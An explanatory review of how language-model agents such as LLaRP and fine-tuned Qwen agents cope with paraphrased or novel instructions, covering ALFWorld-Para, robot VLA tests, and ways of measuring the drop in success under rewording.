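# How well language-model agents handle new instructions and rephrased commands

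## Agents, instructions and what counts as new

A language-model agent is a computer program that receives an instruction in ordinary language, observes an environment and chooses actions over several steps to carry the instruction out. The environment can be a web shop, a simulated kitchen or the table in front of a robot arm. The agent's language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, to predict text. Developers usually train or test an agent on a limited set of instructions. Users then rephrase those instructions or give entirely new ones, and researchers have begun to measure how often the agent still succeeds.

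The command "Put a book in sidetable" comes from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator in which furniture names are single words. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, reworded commands of this kind in 29 systematic ways. The table gives four of their versions, then three commands with different meanings.

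| Command | What changed | What should be true at the end |
|---|---|---|
| put a book in sidetable | (original) | a book is in the side table |
| set a book in the sidetable | the verb | the same |
| could you put a book in the sidetable? | the order became a polite question | the same |
| the sidetable is currently missing a book | the order became a hint | the same |
| put a novel in the end table | both nouns | the same |
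| put a book on the desk | the destination | a book is on the desk |
| put two books in the sidetable | the number | two books are in the side table |
| put every book in the sidetable | the number, now left open | no book remains anywhere else |

A paraphrase rewords an instruction but keeps the same goal, and so the same correct final outcome. An agent is robust to paraphrase if its success rate, the share of attempts in which it reaches the goal, stays the same when only the wording changes. Behaviour generalisation is success at instructions that require behaviour the agent did not encounter in training. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) used this distinction to sort their test instructions in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*. A different goal does not necessarily require new behaviour. For example, "put a book on the desk" requires no new behaviour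 from an agent that practised putting books on desks in training.

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, distinguish a change of words from a change of behaviour by asking whether an expert who succeeds at both commands would act differently. Rewording "put carrot on plate" as "put the orange object on the plate" changes only the text, while replacing it with "put carrot in sink" also changes the expert's movements.

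Some rewordings are doubtful as paraphrases. "The sidetable is currently missing a book" is a paraphrase only if the listener takes it as a request. Kim and colleagues had three annotators check a sample of 328 rewordings and in the end counted nine as questionable, including "tine" for a fork and "cackleberry", a rare old word for an egg.

### What an agent has to go on

Formally, an agent is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action based on the instruction and everything observed so far. The policy is π(a | o₁, …, oₜ, g), where a is an action, o₁ to oₜ are the observations up to step t, and g is the instruction (the goal).

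An agent has other inputs besides the instruction, and these often hint at what to do next. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, with a desk also within reach. Everything in the scene suggests putting the book on the shelf, but whether that is right depends entirely on the instruction. An agent that ignored the instruction would still look competent whenever the user wanted the book on the shelf.

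Most of these environments are also partially observable: the agent never sees all of its surroundings at once. An ALFWorld episode opens with a list of the furniture in a room, but not the objects in or on it. In one sample run from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), the task is to put a clean cloth in the bath. The agent opens a drawer and finds a candle, and it discovers a cloth only when it walks to the countertop. It then takes the cloth, cleans it at the sink and puts it in the bath.

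Kim and colleagues point out that partial observability makes rewording harder to cope with. Suppose the user asks for a novel and the agent finds an object labeled "book 1". Either the user meant this object, or an object labeled "novel" is in a drawer the agent hasn't opened. A person who could see all the labels would know which, but the agent must either commit to the book or keep searching, which takes more steps.

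### Four ways to put a language model in an agent

Szot and colleagues built four kinds of agent for the same simulated home robot, which chooses at each step from 70 ready-made skills such as "pick(apple)" or "navigate(left counter)". The kinds differ in what the language model does and in which weights change. Weights are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts.

The simplest arrangement is a prompted planner. The developer writes a prompt that lists the permitted actions, the objects and a few worked examples, and the language model replies with a plan. In the version that Szot and colleagues built on ChatGPT, the simulator returned a text message when an action failed, and the model revised its plan. This planner received no images. It was not trained on the task either, so the prompt was the only way to steer it.

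A language model can instead encode the instruction as a list of numbers, which a smaller network combines with the camera images to pick the action. Szot and colleagues used the encoder half of Flan-T5, a Google language model, followed by a small recurrent network. When they froze the encoder's weights, the agent mastered only the easy instructions even after 200 million training steps, so they trained the encoder as well.

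Szot and colleagues built their main proposal, LLaRP, from LLaMA, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights. They replaced the layer that outputs words with a small network that outputs actions, and added another small network that converts camera images into the kind of vector that LLaMA normally receives for a word. They trained only these two networks, using reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a reward for success. They kept LLaMA's remaining weights frozen because fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to reason about language.

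The remaining option is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the language model itself on the task, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of recorded demonstrations, and fixes the weights when testing begins. Kim and colleagues examined such agents, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning in ALFWorld. Szot and colleagues also tried fine-tuning all of LLaRP, but training was so slow that they stopped after 15 million steps, so that version's poor scores are weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

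### Two meanings of "frozen"

The word "frozen" causes confusion because researchers apply it to different stages. Szot and colleagues call a language model frozen when its weights stay fixed while the rest of the agent trains. Kim and colleagues describe a program that rewrites the user's instruction and hands it to a "frozen agent", whose weights are fixed only at test time, after reinforcement learning has changed them.

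Neither a prompted planner nor the core language model in LLaRP has its weights updated during training for the task or at test time. The Flan-T5 encoder and the fine-tuned Qwen agents are frozen only at test time, when almost any model is frozen.

The possible causes of a frozen model's failures depend on when its weights were fixed. If they stayed fixed throughout the agent's training, that training cannot have damaged the model's knowledge of words, so the failure comes from the small networks around the model or from a weakness it already had. If the weights were fixed only for the test, training may also have changed how the model uses the words it knows. Evidence about one kind of frozen model therefore does not carry over to the other.

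### ALFWorld and robot models

Much of the evidence comes from ALFWorld, whose instructions are far less varied than its tasks. Shridhar and colleagues defined six types of task: placing an object, examining it under a lamp, cleaning and placing it, heating and placing it, cooling and placing it, and placing two objects of the same kind. Each type has two sentence templates, such as "put a {obj} in {recep}" and "put some {obj} on {recep}", which the simulator fills with object and furniture names. The 3,553 training tasks share these 12 templates.

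Shridhar and colleagues also tested their agent on goals written by people, which contained 66 verbs and 189 nouns absent from the templates, such as "chill" and "grab". With these goals, its success rate in the visual version of the simulator fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3% in new ones. The researchers were surprised that it succeeded even that often. The agent was a small network that used fixed word vectors from BERT, an early language model, so the result is a poor guide to current systems.

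The usual design for real and simulated robots is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers take a vision-language model pretrained on images and text together, then train it on robot data, as *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes.

VLAs vary in how much of this further training reaches the language part. In VLA-Adapter, the language model changes very little, and a separate action network does most of the robot-specific learning. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses VLA-Adapter for that reason, to study understanding separately from movement. Robot training sets can have even less varied language than ALFWorld. The four training suites in *CoTinyVLA* (2026), for example, have 40 base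 instructions in total. Internet-scale pretraining does not reliably make up for this. In robot trials by Gao and colleagues, open-source VLAs often struggled when the instruction changed.

### In and out of distribution

In machine learning, an input is in-distribution when it resembles the examples a system was trained on, and out-of-distribution when it does not. An instruction to an agent can be out-of-distribution because of its wording or its goal.

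The definition is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the internet. "Novel" and "end table" are ordinary English, and both must have appeared many times in Qwen2.5's training data before anyone trained it on household tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, makes the general point that broad pretraining leaves many target domains "less exotic", since the model may have seen something similar. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the researchers found true out-of-distribution data so hard to define for large pretrained models that they began with a toy case. They planned it around a model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then put typing errors into the test stories.

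So a task can be called new only relative to particular data. A survey of language research, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), already distinguished between later training data that differs from the pretraining data and test data that differs from it. For robots, Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, first name a dataset for comparison, which may be everything a policy ever trained on or only a narrow later set. A test task is in-distribution for that dataset if at least one demonstration in the dataset both starts from a matching scene and shows the right behaviour for the task. They consider "unseen" too vague on its own, because it would cover both a new countertop colour and a new kitchen layout.

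The practical way to judge whether an instruction is new to an agent is to compare it with the agent's training instructions, a small and often public set, because nobody can search the full pretraining data of most models. By that standard, "put a novel in the end table" is out-of-distribution for an agent trained on ALFWorld's templates, even though the language model is familiar with every word. A prompted planner has no training instructions, so a drop in its score on reworded commands shows that it is sensitive to wording, but not that task training made it so.

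One of ALFWorld's two test sets, which Shridhar and colleagues call out-of-distribution, has new rooms, but its sentences still come from the same 12 templates. The label can mislead, because an agent can do well on that set without encountering an unfamiliar phrase.

### Why it matters, and where researchers disagree

Anyone who picks an agent by its test score unknowingly relies on the test's wording. GiGPO-7B, one of the fine-tuned Qwen agents that Kim and colleagues tested, reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts on ALFWorld's standard instructions and in 61.8% on the reworded ones. Its lead over Qwen3-14B, a prompted model with twice as many weights, shrank from 13.7 percentage points to 1.7. The lower figure depends on the benchmark's mix of rewordings, so it does not predict what users would experience. Of the 29 kinds of rewording, 18 change both the request and the object names, and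 each kind counts equally.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues object to average success rates on similar grounds in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" is not fit for real customers, and a standard benchmark would not reveal the difference.

Researchers explain such results, and judge how serious they are, in four ways:

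- A language model that stays frozen while the agent trains keeps the grasp of language it gained in pretraining, and the agent can draw on it for wordings and goals that its own training never contained.
- Training on a narrow set of instructions ties an agent to their wording, so that it fails on a synonym whose meaning the underlying model still knows.
- Agents often act on the scene and their own recent steps without using the instruction, and Liu and colleagues found that some carry on even when "xxxx" stands in its place.
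- Stronger models outgrow the problem, a position that Rabanser and colleagues dispute on the ground that greater capability does not automatically bring reliability.

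## How robustness to new wording is measured

To decide between these explanations, researchers need to change the words of an instruction while keeping everything else the same. They run an agent on a set of tasks with the original wording, run it again on the same tasks with paraphrases, and compare the success rates. The size of any drop depends partly on the agent and partly on the researchers' choices, such as who writes the paraphrases and how they calculate the drop.

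### A test from start to finish

Kim and colleagues built ALFWorld-Para, their benchmark of reworded ALFWorld instructions, and tested agents on it in these steps:

1. Choose the tasks. ALFWorld's test in familiar rooms has 240 episodes, some of which repeat an instruction in a different room. The researchers kept one room for each of the 226 distinct instructions, so that no instruction counted twice.
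2. Hold the environment fixed. The new wording replaces the old one when an episode starts. The objects, the permitted actions and the condition for success stay as they were.
3. Write the paraphrases. Each instruction got 29, which makes 6,554 in total.
4. Check that the meaning survived. A language model filtered the candidates, and three people then checked a sample.
5. Run the agent several times on each wording. Three runs with different random seeds came to 19,662 episodes per agent.
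6. Compare the results with the same agent's success rate on the original wording. The researchers measured this rate themselves instead of copying published scores, because a different software version can shift a score slightly.

The second step takes more care in other environments. A robot arm, for example, may grasp or miss a bowl depending on where the bowl starts. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The researchers started both runs of each pair from the same stored position and logged a digital fingerprint of that position to confirm the match.

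Conversations are harder to control because the user speaks more than once. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a customer-service simulation in which a language model plays the customer. They reworded the opening request and told the simulated customer to write its later messages in the same style.

### Writing the paraphrases

Human writers produce the most realistic rewordings, like the goals that people wrote for ALFWorld's original test. But a person often changes the verb, the nouns and the sentence structure at once, so researchers can't tell from a failure which change caused it. Human rewordings also take time and money to collect. Li and colleagues collected none, although they consider them the stronger test.

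Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 wrote ten candidate paraphrases in each of five styles for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks. Writing and checking the whole set cost $7.25. The styles ranged from a simple change of verb to typing errors and complete restructuring. One restructured command states that there is a black bowl "and its new spot is on the plate". The prompt required the model to keep every object, colour and position, and to leave vague instructions vague, since resolving an ambiguity would change the task.

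Rabanser and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite prompts as hurried users might type them, with abbreviations, missing articles and sentence fragments. In one example, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became "whats the population of paris". The answer is the same, but the agent no longer has to work out the country and then its capital. Rewrites like this can make a task easier, which can hide some of an agent's sensitivity to wording.

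Controlled edits can show which part of a sentence matters. Kim and colleagues replaced the nouns in ALFWorld's 12 templates with placeholders and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash reword the rest in nine ways. The model also renamed the objects in two ways, by adding a detail ("hardcover book") or substituting a synonym ("novel"). A program applied each change alone and combined each rewording with each renaming, which gives the 29 types. The model wrote each new noun in four grammatical forms so that the program would avoid errors such as "put a apple".

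In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) used a program with simple rules to reorder sentences, turn them into bullet points or insert an irrelevant remark. They compared the effects of these changes in presentation with those of model-written paraphrases and synonyms.

Scores from different sets of paraphrases are hard to compare, even for the same agent. Rewordings in an earlier robot benchmark lowered one VLA's score by about 33 percentage points on a group of ten LIBERO tasks. Li and colleagues' rewordings, which kept every reference to an object, lowered it by 10.4 points.

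### Checking that the meaning survived

A paraphrase that changes the task makes the test unfair, because an agent that follows the new wording correctly may still fail. One automatic check uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Researchers can reject any paraphrase whose similarity to the original instruction is below a chosen threshold.

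Li and colleagues checked each candidate rewording with an embedding threshold of 0.55 and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5. The judge saw only the original instruction and the candidate, and decided whether both would require a competent robot to do exactly the same thing in every situation. Of about 2,000 candidates, the judge rejected 115 and the embedding threshold rejected three. One rejected candidate used the word "drop" where the original asked for careful placement. Its cosine similarity was 0.93, far above the threshold, because a single word can change what a robot should do while the sentence stays almost the same.

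The judge was still more lenient than a human reviewer. One of the researchers reviewed the 240 paraphrases given to the robots and decided that 78, or 32%, changed the task. When the team recalculated each drop without those 78, every result stayed within its original 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Faulty paraphrases therefore do not seem to explain the drops in this study. The reviewer worked alone and knew the hypotheses, so the 32% figure is uncertain.

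Kim and colleagues found far fewer problems in ALFWorld-Para. They counted nine rewordings as questionable, under 3% of their sample, although the annotators had unanimously approved only 88.1%. LIBERO's longer sentences may explain part of the difference. Many identify a bowl by its position between other objects, which makes them easier to reword incorrectly.

Checks also differ in what they count as equivalent. Zhang and Guo's judge accepted a rewrite if correct solutions would give the same answer, a standard that the Paris question meets. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call software tools, scores paraphrases from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means the intent survived but some detail became ambiguous, and 1 means the intent was lost. Unlike a yes-or-no check, a graded scale lets readers see how many paraphrases are borderline.

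### Three ways to calculate the drop

Let A₀ be an agent's success rate on the original instructions and Aₚ its success rate on the paraphrases. Researchers commonly report one of three figures:

- absolute drop = A₀ − Aₚ, in percentage points
- relative drop = (A₀ − Aₚ) / A₀, the share of the original success that disappears
- capped ratio = min(Aₚ / A₀, 1), the share that remains, with a maximum of 1

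Rabanser and colleagues measure prompt robustness with the capped ratio. When paraphrases lower the score, this ratio equals 1 minus the relative drop. The table shows all three measures for two agents that Kim and colleagues tested, the fine-tuned GiGPO-7B and the prompted Qwen2.5-7B.

| Agent | Original | Paraphrased | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Capped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B | 95.8% | 61.8% | 34.0 points | 35.5% | 0.645 |
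| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 29.0% | 25.0 points | 46.3% | 0.537 |

GiGPO-7B looks less robust than Qwen2.5-7B by absolute drop and more robust by relative drop. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. Rewording reduces GiGPO-7B's successes by 34 per 100 requests and Qwen2.5-7B's by 25, but Qwen2.5-7B loses a larger share of its original successes. Someone choosing between the two should look first at the paraphrased success rates, where GiGPO-7B leads by more than two to one.

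Low starting scores distort both measures. An agent can't lose more points than it started with, so its absolute drop must be small. The untrained 1.5-billion-weight model in the same study fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, a loss of 2.5 points but 44.6% of its original score. Kim and colleagues warn that when the original score is low, it is hard to separate sensitivity to wording from general instability.

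The cap can also make an agent appear slightly sensitive to wording when it isn't. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% on any wording, but by chance it scores 48% on one set of paraphrases and 52% on another. Dividing these by 50% gives ratios of 0.96 and 1.04, which average to 1. The cap reduces the second ratio to 1, so the average falls to 0.98. The cap also hides any real improvement on paraphrases.

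### Comparing paraphrases with plain reruns

A success rate can stay the same while many individual results change. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks twice with the original wording and once with a paraphrase. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Comparison | First run | Second run | Success to failure | Failure to success | Tasks that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, original wording and then a paraphrase | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
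| Agent A, original wording twice | 60 | 60 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Agent B, original wording twice | 60 | 60 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the reruns, Agent A's results change almost as often when the instruction stays the same as when it is reworded, so Agent A is erratic. Agent B is steady until the wording changes, so the paraphrases very probably caused most of its 30 flips. The other two measures miss this difference, since the average shows no effect of wording on either agent and the flip count alone suggests a large effect on both.

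An agent's results vary between identical runs, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to changes in server load. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested six agent configurations ten times each on a benchmark of software repairs and found that a configuration's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Slow pages and server errors add to the variation for web agents. According to *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), two runs of a web agent can have nearly the same average and still disagree on many individual tasks.

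Li and colleagues measured this variation for their robots. Two runs of the same configuration had different outcomes on 21 of 500 episodes, about 4%, and they calculated from this that a test of that size could reliably detect a drop of 2.6 points or more. For a weaker policy, outcomes differed between runs on 8% of 250 episodes, so one agent's figure can't be assumed to apply to another.

They used McNemar's test to check whether, among the tasks that flipped between success and failure, losses outnumbered gains by more than chance would explain. The test suits a question about the average, but it would detect no drop in the invented example, where 15 losses balance 15 gains. Detecting Agent B's instability therefore requires the comparison with reruns.

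Zhang and Guo measure an inconsistency rate, the share of rewordings on which the agent's final answer differs from its answer to the original question, whether or not either answer is correct. This rate includes ordinary run-to-run variation, but their main result is less affected because it is the difference between two rates, and random variation should affect both similarly. They compared paraphrases and synonyms with changes in presentation, after matching the two groups for how much of the text they altered. Across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and prompting method, paraphrases and synonyms changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often.

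Researchers can also use repeated runs to score each task's consistency. Rabanser and colleagues run every task five times and compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two. Consistent failure earns the same score as consistent success, so the score does not measure ability. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends the intraclass correlation, the fraction of variation in the results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between reruns.

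Running more episodes does not make up for testing few tasks. Li and colleagues estimated one drop at 38 points from 250 episodes, with a 95% interval of roughly 31 to 45 points. Those episodes covered only ten tasks, and the interval widened to between 22 and 53 points when the researchers accounted for the chance that ten different tasks would have given a different result.

### Agents that ignore the instruction

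An agent that ignores its instruction gets a perfect score for paraphrase robustness. Its behaviour depends only on the scene, so its success rate is the same for every wording. Its absolute drop is 0 and its capped ratio is 1, the same as for an agent that understands every paraphrase.

A blank-instruction control can show whether an agent relies on its instruction. Researchers remove, scramble or swap the instruction but leave the scene and the success condition unchanged. An agent that needs the instruction should fail at most tasks, except where it happens to guess the goal. If it still succeeds as often as before, its score on paraphrased instructions is not evidence that it understood them.

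Li and colleagues point out that results from a blank prompt alone are ambiguous. Success does not show that an agent ignores language, because it may follow readable instructions and fall back on habit only when it receives none. Failure is also ambiguous, because an empty instruction may be so unlike the training data that it disrupts the agent's behaviour.

They therefore replaced the instruction with one for another task from the same set, which the robot had been trained on, and still scored the robot on the original task. If A_w is the success rate with this wrong instruction, the share of the score that depends on language is (A₀ − A_w) / A₀.

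Comparing only the drop in success from original to paraphrased wording can make two very different agents look equally robust. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two agents both succeed in 90% of attempts with the original wording and 81% with paraphrases. With a wrong instruction, the first agent still succeeds in 81% of attempts and the second in 0%. Only 9 points of the first agent's score depended on the instruction, and it lost all of them with paraphrases. The second agent's entire score depended on the instruction, and it kept 81 of its 90 points.

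This share is an upper limit, because a fluent wrong instruction can also lead an agent to do something else. The swap works best when both tasks are possible in the scene. If the wrong instruction mentions an object that is not there, the test measures how the agent handles an impossible request.

### Average or worst wording

A researcher with several paraphrases of each task must also decide how to combine the results. The average estimates how often users would succeed if the paraphrases resemble the mix of wordings users choose. This mix can greatly change the average. In ALFWorld-Para, GiGPO-7B succeeded in about 88% of attempts when the instruction kept the original object names and in 12.1% when it used synonyms. Synonyms appear in 10 of the 29 paraphrase types, so the average was 61.8%. If only one request in ten used a synonym, the average would be about 80%.

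Worst-case scoring gives each task the lowest result among its wordings. Suppose one agent succeeds on four of the five wordings of every task, and another succeeds on all five wordings of 80% of the tasks but fails every wording of the rest. Both average 80%, but their worst-case scores are 0% and 80%. Rabanser and colleagues consider this difference important in practice because a developer can find a fixed set of failing tasks and block or repair them, while failures that depend on a customer's wording are harder to anticipate. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), which covered ChatGPT and six open models, reports that it was difficult to predict which wording of a question would do worst.

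The worst case is also very sensitive to chance. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time regardless of wording has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of failing at least once if researchers run it once on each of ten paraphrases. Its worst-case score would be around 35%, and adding more paraphrases would lower it further. Worst-case figures therefore need several runs per wording, and they are comparable only between tests with the same number of paraphrases.

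Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, compared 20 language models on 39 tasks and found that changing the instruction template could alter both the models' scores and their ranking. They recommended choosing a measure to suit its purpose. For example, a company that writes its own fixed prompt can test several versions and keep the best. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) applies this best-prompt measure to small models that handle routine subtasks inside an agent. Even with the best of four phrasings, only three of 112 raw scores reached the level the researchers required.

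The score on the best wording is of little use for judging how an agent handles requests from the public, since users write those themselves. The average is a reasonable guide when a failed request does little harm and the user can try again. The worst-case score should count for more when an agent issues refunds or deletes files, because one misreading may be impossible to undo.

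## The case that a frozen language model brings its grasp of language with it

A language model learns from ordinary text that "put away", "place" and "stow" can all describe the same act. An agent learns much less about language from its household training instructions, because they repeat a few sentence patterns. Supporters of freezing therefore keep the language model's weights fixed and train only the parts that connect it to camera images and robot actions. The agent should then understand a request in new words because its language model already could.

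This argument claims both that pretraining helps and that freezing the pretrained weights helps, and the two claims need separate tests. Researchers test the first by comparing a pretrained agent with one that starts from random weights, and the second by comparing an agent whose pretrained weights stay fixed during training with one whose weights change. Most of the favourable evidence concerns pretraining, and direct tests of freezing have been less encouraging.

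### Pretrained encoders and frozen planners

The idea predates today's large language models. *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020), by Hill and colleagues, tested agents on commands such as "put a … on the …" with the nouns replaced by synonyms, and on free-form instructions from people. Agents with pretrained language weights were substantially more accurate, especially on synonyms, and the gain was much larger with BERT, which represents each word according to the sentence around it. Even people found the free-form instructions hard, with an estimated accuracy of 69% on the putting task.

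*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) presented SayCan, a robot planner with a frozen language model. The model judged which of the robot's ready-made skills would help with a request, and separate value functions estimated whether each skill was feasible in the current situation. The researchers found that using a better language model was enough to improve the robot, as one would expect if the robot's understanding came from that model.

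### How LLaRP works

LLaRP, the agent that Szot and colleagues built around a frozen LLaMA, tests the idea more fully, because images and actions pass through the language model too. Its policy at step t is

π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g) = D(ψ(E_T(l₁), …, E_T(l_k), E_V(o₁), …, E_V(oₜ)))

Here l₁ to l_k are the words, or pieces of words, in the instruction g, and o₁ to oₜ are the camera images so far. The calculation runs from the inside outwards:

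1. E_T, LLaMA's own input layer, converts each piece of the instruction into a vector.
2. E_V converts each image into a vector of the same length. It consists of a frozen vision network and a small trainable layer.
3. ψ, the frozen core of LLaMA, processes the whole sequence and returns a vector for each position.
4. D, a small trainable network, takes the vector for the latest image and gives a probability to each of the 70 skills.

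The instruction therefore reaches LLaMA's core just as ordinary text would.

Szot and colleagues describe their training signal as sparse, which normally means that an agent earns a reward only for finishing a task. Their formula also rewards progress:

reward per step = 10 × success + 5 × subgoal − 0.1 × invalid action − 0.01

For "find an apple and put it away in the fridge", the agent earns 5 at the step when it picks up the apple and 10 at the step when it completes the task. It loses 0.1 for each impossible action and 0.01 for every step. The researchers list this reward as dense when they compare their benchmark with others. LLaRP needed no demonstrations, but it was rewarded for intermediate progress as well as for finishing the task.

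The benchmark, Language Rearrangement, has 150,000 training instructions and 1,000 test tasks, and the agent has 32 steps to finish each task. A program generated the instructions from templates, with 11 phrasings for each kind of goal. ALFWorld has only two phrasings for each type of task, so LLaRP had far more practice with varied wording than an ALFWorld agent does. Some of LLaRP's tolerance of rewording may come from that practice rather than from LLaMA.

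### What LLaRP could follow

LLaRP succeeded on 42% of the unseen instructions. The best baseline, the agent with a Flan-T5 encoder, reached 25%, and the ChatGPT planner reached 22%. A version of LLaRP that started from random weights reached 17%. The table gives success rates for the ten test sets, all in unfamiliar houses. The overall figures leave out the top row, where the instructions are familiar.

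| Test set | What is new | LLaRP | Flan-T5 agent | LLaRP from random weights | ChatGPT planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New houses | only the house | 96% | 95% | 90% | 52% |
| Simple rephrasing | verbs and word order | 92% | 85% | 59% | 58% |
| Context | a need, such as fixing a loose screw, replaces the object's name | 34% | 15% | 4% | 10% |
| Irrelevant text | an extra sentence, for example about a pear | 32% | 5% | 13% | 11% |
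| Referring expressions | "round red fruit" for an apple | 26% | 6% | 3% | 24% |
| Spatial descriptions | furniture identified by what stands beside it | 8% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Novel objects | an object missing from the single-object training commands | 95% | 83% | 58% | 61% |
| Three objects | training had at most two | 47% | 19% | 15% | 24% |
| Conditionals | "if the fridge is open …" | 39% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
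| "All" of an object | the number is left open | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Simple rephrasing provides the best support for the view. LLaRP's success rate was 4 percentage points lower on rephrased instructions than on familiar instructions in new houses. The drop was 10 points for the Flan-T5 agent and 31 for the version with random weights. That last version succeeded on 90% of the training instructions, so its problem was the new wording. It also had 2 billion weights to LLaRP's 7 billion, which may explain part of the gap. The ChatGPT planner, which had no task training, did slightly better on rephrased instructions than on the originals.

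In a stricter version of the benchmark, one impossible action ended the attempt and the agent had to signal when it had finished. LLaRP's overall success rate fell from 42% to 28%, but simple rephrasing still did not hurt its performance. It succeeded on 61% of familiar instructions in new houses and 62% of rephrased ones. These figures come from a single training run in which the agent was still improving.

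Szot and colleagues report that LLaRP averages 38% success across five sets of paraphrased instructions, but the rates vary widely. It succeeds on 92% of instructions with new verbs and word order, 8% of those with spatial descriptions, and 34%, 32% and 26% in the other three sets. Without the spatial set, the average would be 46%. Several of the sets also test more than wording. For example, an agent can't use "to the right of the counter" without knowing how the kitchen is arranged.

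LLaRP's average for new behaviour, 45%, is just as mixed. In Szot and colleagues' table, the Flan-T5 agent scored 28% on new behaviour and 23% on paraphrases, and the individual test sets confirm those figures. Yet they write that this agent did worse on new behaviour, and they infer that letting the language model help choose actions matters especially there. LLaRP led the agent by similar margins on both, 17 points on new behaviour and 15 on paraphrases.

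Handling new wording and reaching new goals are separate abilities in other environments too. In *CrafText Benchmark* (2025), the agent PPO-T+ fell from 45% on its training instructions to 35% on paraphrases, one of the two largest drops among four agents. But it did best of the four on goals with new objects, at 28%.

### How LLaRP failed

When a user asked for something to play a sport with, or something to clean up a spill, LLaRP never picked up the right object and wandered between pieces of furniture. It failed the same way on some instructions that called a lemon a "yellow round fruit" or a plum a "purple fruit". Yet it found a banana from "yellow curved fruit" and brought a screwdriver for a loose screw. The training text for LLaMA, its frozen language model, almost certainly included the fact that plums are purple, so keeping LLaMA's weights fixed did not ensure that the trained parts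 of LLaRP could use what LLaMA had learned.

When an instruction included an irrelevant sentence, LLaRP sometimes moved an object mentioned in neither the request nor that sentence, so these errors were not simply mix-ups between the two objects in the text.

When asked to move three objects, the agent moved two, the most it had ever moved in training. It often left the second apple behind when given a command with "all the apples". Leaving objects behind can't fully explain a success rate of 0%, because some houses contained only one object of the requested kind, and moving that one should have been enough.

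The conditional instructions told LLaRP to move one object if the fridge was open and another if it was closed, but LLaRP did not check the fridge first. The fridge was open in half of the episodes, so an agent that always moved the same object and otherwise made no mistakes would succeed about 50% of the time. LLaRP's 39% success rate is therefore no evidence that it understood the word "if".

A later agent from the same group, described in *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the spatial problem. The robot was told to move a strawberry "to the right of the left counter", where the sink is, but put it on the right counter.

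### Does freezing explain LLaRP's results?

The fine-tuned version of LLaRP succeeded on only 1% of unseen instructions, but this is weak evidence for freezing because its 15 million training steps were too few for it to learn the task. It succeeded on only 30% of the training instructions, and the frozen version needed 50 to 100 million steps to level off.

The strongest baseline, a Flan-T5 agent, is evidence against this view because it mastered the harder instructions only when its encoder was trained too. Another baseline used the same frozen LLaMA as LLaRP, but only to encode the instruction for a small recurrent network. It reached 31% on the training instructions but only 2% overall, compared with 42% for LLaRP, so performance depended heavily on the network around the frozen model. Szot and colleagues suggest that LLaMA made a poor encoder because its developers had not trained it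 as one.

When trained on 55 Atari video games, which come with no instructions, LLaRP also beat the version with random weights on 43 of them. Part of what LLaRP gains from pretraining may therefore be a general ability to process sequences, separate from any grasp of language. But a larger frozen core helped with language. In a single run with LLaMA's 13-billion-weight model, the paraphrase average rose from 38% to 44%, while "all" instructions stayed at 0%.

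The 2024 study ran a partly unfrozen agent on the same test sets. Szot and colleagues started from LLaVA, a model that handles images as well as text, and adapted it with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's original weights. Their agent named its actions in words, such as "pick apple", using the model's normal text output. It had a 51% success rate overall, against 42% for an agent with a separate action network. Both agents reached 92% on simple rephrasing. The agent that named its actions in words did better with irrelevant text (66% against 32%) and with three objects (80% against 47%), but worse on spatial descriptions (0% against 8%).

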